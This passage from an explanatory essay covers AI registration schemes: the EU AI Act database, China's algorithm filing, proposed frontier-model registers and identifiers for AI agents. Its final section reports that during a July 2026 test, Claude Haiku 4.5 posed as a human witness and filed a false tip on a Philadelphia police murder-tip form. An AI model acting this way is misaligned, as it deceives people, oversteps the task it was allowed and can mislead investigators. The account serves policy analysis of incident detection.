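| Provider or authority in law enforcement, migration, asylum or border control | A reduced entry, without the summaries of the assessments | The Commission and certain national authorities |
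| Private company that uses a high-risk system | Nothing | – |

Systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply, go into national registers instead.

Suppose a city buys software that assesses applications for housing benefit. The maker registers the software and the city registers its use, so an applicant can find both entries and read a summary of the city's assessment of the risks. A public authority is not allowed to use such software if it is missing from the database, although nobody has to approve the entry first.

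If a bank buys software that scores loan applicants, the register names the maker but not the bank. A journalist can see that the product is on sale in Spain but not which Spanish banks use it. The Act does require the bank to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. That notice is arguably more useful to an applicant than a database they would never open, but it is of little use to a researcher who wants to know how many banks rely on the same model.

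The EU database of high-risk AI systems will contain hardly any robots. It excludes systems that are high-risk because they are safety components of regulated products, so a delivery robot would be in it only if someone used it for one of the purposes in Annex III of the AI Act. The database is therefore a poor substitute for the robot register that the European Parliament proposed in 2017.

The closed section is the most obvious loss for the public, because police and border systems can do people the most harm and those affected have little chance of finding out about them otherwise. There are reasons for some secrecy, since a smuggler could learn from a detailed description of a customs model. But the reduced entry also hides which product a police force uses, which Hampshire and Thames Valley Police in Britain published voluntarily. Regulators can still see the closed section, and bodies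 that protect fundamental rights can request documents from regulators under a power that the EU reworded in 2026.

### How public authorities came to register

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 required only providers to register. Civil society groups, including AlgorithmWatch and European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations, argued that this would show which systems were for sale but not where they were used. They wanted deployers in the database as well, because the same software can do much more harm in one office than in another. In November 2021 more than a hundred organisations backed a joint statement that included this demand.

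In April 2022 the two members leading the work in Parliament, Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, took up part of it, proposing that public authorities register their use. The member states, negotiating in the Council, accepted the principle that December but wanted to exempt law enforcement, border control, immigration and asylum authorities. Parliament's position of June 2023 would instead have extended the requirement to the very large technology companies that EU competition law calls "gatekeepers", and let other private deployers register voluntarily.

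The final deal left out the gatekeepers and required police and border authorities to register in a closed section instead of exempting them. The groups that had pressed for a public record of police systems cannot read that section.

### Systems that providers judge not to be high-risk

A system in one of the Annex III areas can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. A program that puts CVs into a uniform format might be exempt, but one that ranks the candidates would not be. The provider decides whether its system is exempt, and under Article 49(2) it must still enter an exempt system in the database.

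In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delete that duty as part of a package to simplify the AI Act. Providers would still have had to write down their reasoning and show it to authorities on request. EDRi's *AI Omnibus* (2026) presents a letter in which 60 organisations, public authorities and individuals argued for keeping the duty. They said that without it the Act would come close to self-regulation, and that deleting it would save a company only about €100 by the Commission's own estimate. The EU's data protection authorities also objected in a joint opinion of 20 January 2026, warning that the change would reduce accountability and tempt providers to claim the exception without good cause.

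The objectors had the better argument. An authority can request a provider's reasoning only if it knows about the system, and the Act expressly refers authorities to the database when they check for wrong classifications. Honest providers that judge their own products too generously are a more likely problem than dishonest ones, and they would register, even if dishonest providers might not.

The legislators kept the duty and shortened the form. In recital 22 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they call registration of these systems "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" but want the requirements to be more proportionate. The regulation deletes two fields from Annex VIII:

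- point 7, a short summary of the grounds for treating the system as not high-risk
- point 9, the member states in which the system is available

The provider still has to name the legal condition it relies on. A reader who looks up the CV program will see that the provider considers it a narrow procedural task, but not why, or whether the program is on sale in their country. An authority can ask for the full assessment, but a journalist or a rejected applicant can't. Since the provider must write the assessment anyway, leaving out a summary can't save much work.

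### When registration starts

The 2026 regulation also postponed the main duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, but the delay covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and registration is in Section 5. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which sets out the amendments in order, shows no change to Articles 49 and 71. Formally, Article 49 has therefore applied since 2 August 2026.

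In practice, the EU AI Act's registration duty probably requires nothing yet. Article 6, which determines whether a system is high-risk or falls under the exception, is in Section 1 and does not apply to Annex III systems until December 2027. Until then, no system has the legal status that triggers registration. The ban on public authorities using unregistered systems is in Section 3, so it starts on the same date. Any entries in the database before then will be voluntary or early, and readers will not be able to infer anything from a system's absence.

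Even after that, many systems can stay unregistered for years. The Act will apply to high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly, and the European Union has clarified that selling one unit before the deadline exempts later units of the same type and model. A company that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 could keep selling it unregistered as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. For systems intended for public authorities, the exception ends on 2 August 2030.

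## Should AI services, frontier models and AI agents be registered?

The EU database will be mostly public, but some AI registers are mainly for officials, and researchers have proposed more of them. Since 2022, China has required certain online services to file their algorithms with its internet regulator. In the United States, legal scholars and technologists have called for a register of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Others want identifiers for AI agents, which are systems that use websites or software to carry out tasks with little supervision.

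A modest register of frontier models, or of the firms that build them, seems worthwhile, but it can easily turn into a licensing system, as has happened in China with chatbots. AI agents are too numerous and short-lived to list individually in an official register. The companies that run them could automatically give each agent an identifier, and these identifiers would help most with accidents caused by firms that have nothing to hide.

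### China's algorithm filing

China's duty to register began in March 2022 with rules on recommendation algorithms, which choose the posts or videos a user sees. It applies to services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", in practice those that could influence many people. Within ten working days of launching, the provider must give the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) its name, the form of the service, where it applies the algorithm, the algorithm's type, a self-assessment and the text it proposes to publish. Rules of July 2023 extended the duty to generative AI services such as chatbots, as the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise explains in the ChinaTalk newsletter article *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*.

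The public sees little of what companies file. When the CAC released the first thirty entries in August 2022, most were a single page with six short answers. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) quotes the entry for the "hot search" list on the social network Weibo, which contains little that an outsider could not have guessed. The formula it describes adds up how much people search for, discuss and spread a topic, then multiplies the sum by an "interaction rate coefficient". Sheehan and Du inferred from screenshots in the manual for companies that the regulator also receives the name and source of each training dataset, a statement on the use of biometric or other personal data, and a security self-assessment. They found no sign that companies hand over their code.

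Officially, the 2022 rules are meant to stop algorithms from endangering national security or the public interest. They also address monopolies and the dangerous working conditions of delivery drivers dispatched by an algorithm. Zhuang Rongwen, the head of the CAC, spoke in August 2024 of "inclusive and prudent yet agile governance" and promised to streamline the filing of large models and lower its cost. Sheehan and Du defend filing on more practical grounds. They argue that officials previously didn't know what information they lacked, and that even a thin filing helps them work out what to ask next. They also mention a report that ByteDance employees had to explain their algorithms to the CAC in metaphors, so it is doubtful that the regulator could make much use of the unpublished part of the filings at first.

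Companies have ten working days after launch to file, so they do not need permission to launch. For generative AI, however, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has added a second and much harder procedure. According to Bit Wise, companies give the authorities test accounts before release and may have to retrain the model several times until officials are satisfied. They also submit a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Everyone interviewed for Bit Wise in the spring of 2024 agreed that the tests are mainly about content, which fits the legal requirement that chatbots represent "core socialist values".

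Scholars disagree about whether this is licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor, cites lawyers who observed that many firms now only register their security assessments and don't need a licence. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, concludes that regulators made registration work like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. The ordinary filing is largely a formality, so Zhang's description may be right for many services, but Sheehan's fits public chatbots better. A company that has to wait for approval before it can launch needs a licence, even if the process is called registration. This is true even if, as one lawyer told Bit Wise, it isn't really possible to fail because a company can always adjust its model and try again.

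The CAC had accepted 190 models by August 2024, and by its own count the total passed 700 at the end of 2025. It publishes only successful filings, so these figures don't show how many companies gave up or are still waiting. The news outlet 36kr estimated in May 2024 that about 45 per cent of 305 Chinese models had completed the process. Academic institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have wanted to release them, so the models that hadn't completed it weren't necessarily rejected.

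This is an effective way to control what chatbots say. Bit Wise points out that the same power could one day keep dangerous frontier models offline. A government that wants to block dangerous models without controlling what chatbots say would have to limit by law what its officials may test for.

### A register of frontier models

In July 2023 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly called for an American register. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, they argued that the public could not see who might be responsible for the benefits and risks of generative AI. They wanted the government to start by gathering basic information through a simple registration process.

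Hadfield later helped write a detailed design, *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024). Developers would register a model before releasing it and confirm or update the entry twice a year. The entry would name the developer and describe what the model does, whether it is open source, how many parameters it has and roughly how its architecture works. It would also cover the computing power, hardware and data used in training, the security measures protecting the model, the developer's own test results, and how the developer monitors the model after release. Most of the entry would be confidential.

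Suppose researchers discover that a popular training dataset contains instructions for making a dangerous pathogen. A government with a register that listed each model's training data could find the models trained on that dataset within hours and would know whom to call. Otherwise, it would have to write to every developer it knew of and rely on them to answer honestly.

A licensing authority examines a product or a firm and can refuse permission. McKernon and colleagues propose registration instead, in which the government would record what developers report without setting a standard for the model to meet. They think it is too early for licensing because tests of AI safety are still immature.

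Under their proposal, developers who fail to register would nonetheless pay a fine of a percentage of their annual turnover, and businesses would have to check that a model is in the register before using it. This is still registration as long as the authority must accept every complete entry. If officials could delay an entry while they asked for more tests, the duty to check would in effect ban sales of the model until they accepted it, and the register would work much like China's procedure for chatbots. The law should therefore give officials a short deadline for accepting complete entries and no discretion to refuse them.

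Opponents also fear that registration will lead to stricter rules later. McKernon and colleagues deny that they want a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they list licences, restricted access to the most powerful models and compulsory off-switches among the measures that a register would make possible. Developers who fear those measures have good reason to oppose the register. But if some of the measures may become necessary, that is a reason to support it, because regulators would otherwise have to write the rules without knowing which models exist.

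Other objections are more practical. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2023), Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and colleagues at Stanford question whether four popular proposals, including registration, are technically and institutionally feasible. One difficulty is deciding which models to include. McKernon and colleagues suggest setting the threshold just above the strongest existing models, measured by parameters, training data and computing power. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to notify the government of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a threshold that no model had reached when McKernon and colleagues wrote. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

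These thresholds go out of date as training methods improve. If training a model takes 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations today and better methods cut that to a third, an equally capable model will take only 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. That is half the threshold, so its developer will not have to register it. Officials can lower the threshold, but they will usually do so some time after the methods have improved.

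Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would avoid the problem by regulating large AI developers instead of particular models or their uses. Their proposal is about regulation in general, but the same approach would work for a register. A firm that spends billions on AI would stay on the list however it trained its next model. But the register would miss a small firm with an unusually capable model.

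Registration would take the largest developers little work, since they already have nearly all the information in the proposed entry. A stronger objection is that it could expose trade secrets, especially the sources of training data. Keeping the register confidential would protect these secrets only if the government could keep hackers out, and it would also exclude journalists, who did much to get Britain's algorithm register filled. As a compromise, the government could publish the names of the models and developers but keep the technical fields confidential.

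Open models, which anyone can download and modify, are the hardest case. The original developer can register its own version, but a business that uses someone else's modified copy would have to find out whether the original entry covers it. McKernon and colleagues would let developers register related models as a family, but this helps little when the related models belong to other people.

The EU has gone furthest towards a public list. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model meets the condition for "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations were used to train it. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of these models. No list appeared when this duty took effect in August 2025. The list would identify the models subject to the Act's extra rules, but it need not include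 the test results or training details that McKernon and colleagues want governments to have.

New York has chosen to register firms. Its RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, starting in 2027. The main bills in Congress focus on stronger powers. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals would each create a regulator that could block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before release, which is licensing. None of these proposals is law. A regulator with such powers would presumably have to keep a list of models anyway.

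### Identifiers for AI agents

A hotel that receives 500 false bookings from an AI agent needs to know which running copy of the model made them and who is responsible for that copy. A register of models would be of little help, because the hotel may be able to look up the model's developer, but thousands of customers could be using the same model.

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose giving each running copy, or "instance", its own identifier. An instance is roughly one chat session with one user. They compare the identifier to the tail number of an individual aircraft, which leads to that aircraft's maintenance and incident history. In the simplest case, where a company runs the agent for its customers, it could work like this:

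1. When a customer starts an agent, the company generates a unique code. It attaches or links to other information, such as its own name, the system's safety documentation and any earlier incidents, and signs the whole package digitally.
2. The company's software sends the package along with the agent's requests to other websites.
3. The website checks the signature, which shows that the company issued the package and that nobody has altered it. The website also needs proof that the package belongs to this agent, because an attacker could copy a genuine one.
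4. If the agent causes damage, the website gives the code to the company, which looks up the session and the customer in its records.

The signature proves who issued the information but not that it is true, so a website still has to decide whether it trusts the company. A public register could help by listing the companies that issue identifiers, with their legal names and the keys for checking their signatures. The agent would gain no legal status from its identifier, not even partial legal capacity.

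Registering AI agents does not require an authority to enter each one by hand. An agent can be copied in an instant and may exist for only a few seconds, which raises doubts about whether it can be registered at all. Martin Ebers raised a similar doubt about a register of machines. In *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025), every run and every copy of a short-lived agent gets its own identifier. Chan and colleagues suggest linking an agent's code to that of any further agents it creates, so that an investigator who finds one can find the rest. A central list is also unnecessary. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) describes global identifiers that point back to an agent's home system, which can confirm that the agent exists.

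This reply works less well for people who run an agent on their own computer, where no company issues a code or keeps records. Criminals will often choose this option, or steal somebody else's identifier. Websites could respond by limiting what unidentified agents may do. Chan and colleagues suggest, for instance, that services handling financial transactions could slow down agents without an ID but should still give them access. That would make large-scale abuse harder without stopping it. Identifiers are therefore a fairly weak defence against crime, and better suited to identifying which legitimate company's agent has malfunctioned.

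*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), a later paper by Chan and others, adds that an identifier would let a service act against the particular agent causing harm. A hotel could block the one that made the false bookings and keep serving the other customers of the same company. The paper also warns that attackers could use identifiers to target particular agents and their users.

Privacy is a more serious problem. If an agent presented the same code to a pharmacy, a bank and a dating site, the three could combine what they knew about its user. A new code for each session reduces this risk, and the company can keep the user's name out of the part that websites see. Chan and colleagues would reserve access to the name for high-stakes uses and perhaps for government authorities. They concede that data breaches and legal investigations could still expose it, and that anyone who obtains a name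 can pass it on.

Identifiers could also give a few companies a lot of power. If the biggest websites accepted only codes from five large AI firms, a small developer's agents would be shut out even if they were safe. Chan and colleagues cite HTTPS, the standard for secure websites, which became normal without a central enforcer because browsers, search engines and others pushed for it. This suggests that identifiers could spread in the same way, but it also shows how much a few browser makers can decide for everyone else. An open register of issuers, which any company could join by proving its legal identity, would reduce this danger.

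Work on agent identity is moving from theory towards technical standards. In *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), Hadfield and the economist Andrew Koh discuss identity and registration among the institutions that markets may need. In February 2026 the US standards agency NIST published a concept paper on how organisations could identify their AI agents and control what the agents may do. The paper deals with security inside organisations and does not propose a public register.

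### The false tip in Philadelphia

An incident on 18 July 2026 gives some idea of what identifiers could achieve. The AI company Anthropic was testing its model Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent and perform tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips on unsolved murders. The model filled in the form as though it were a witness, writing "I may have information regarding this case," according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

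The tip went to spam and never reached investigators. Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them. Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September (Novaknown, *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive*, 2026) and notified the police on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), so detection took 72 days and notification another nine. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers several kinds of incident, Anthropic judged that the cases it had identified had minimal real-world impact.

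An identifier could have shortened only the 72 days, though this is an inference. If the police form had checked for identifiers automatically, it could have rejected the tip or notified Anthropic the same night. Anthropic's software would have had to attach the identifier itself, because the model was posing as a human and might have left it out. A code in the text of the tip would have achieved nothing, because no investigator read the tip. If one had read it and become suspicious, they could have used the code to find out which company to call.

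An identifier would probably not have shortened the nine days, since Anthropic already had the logs and could recognise its own model without one. A legal deadline for reporting such incidents would have been more useful at that stage. Listing Claude Haiku 4.5 in a model register would not have shortened either delay.
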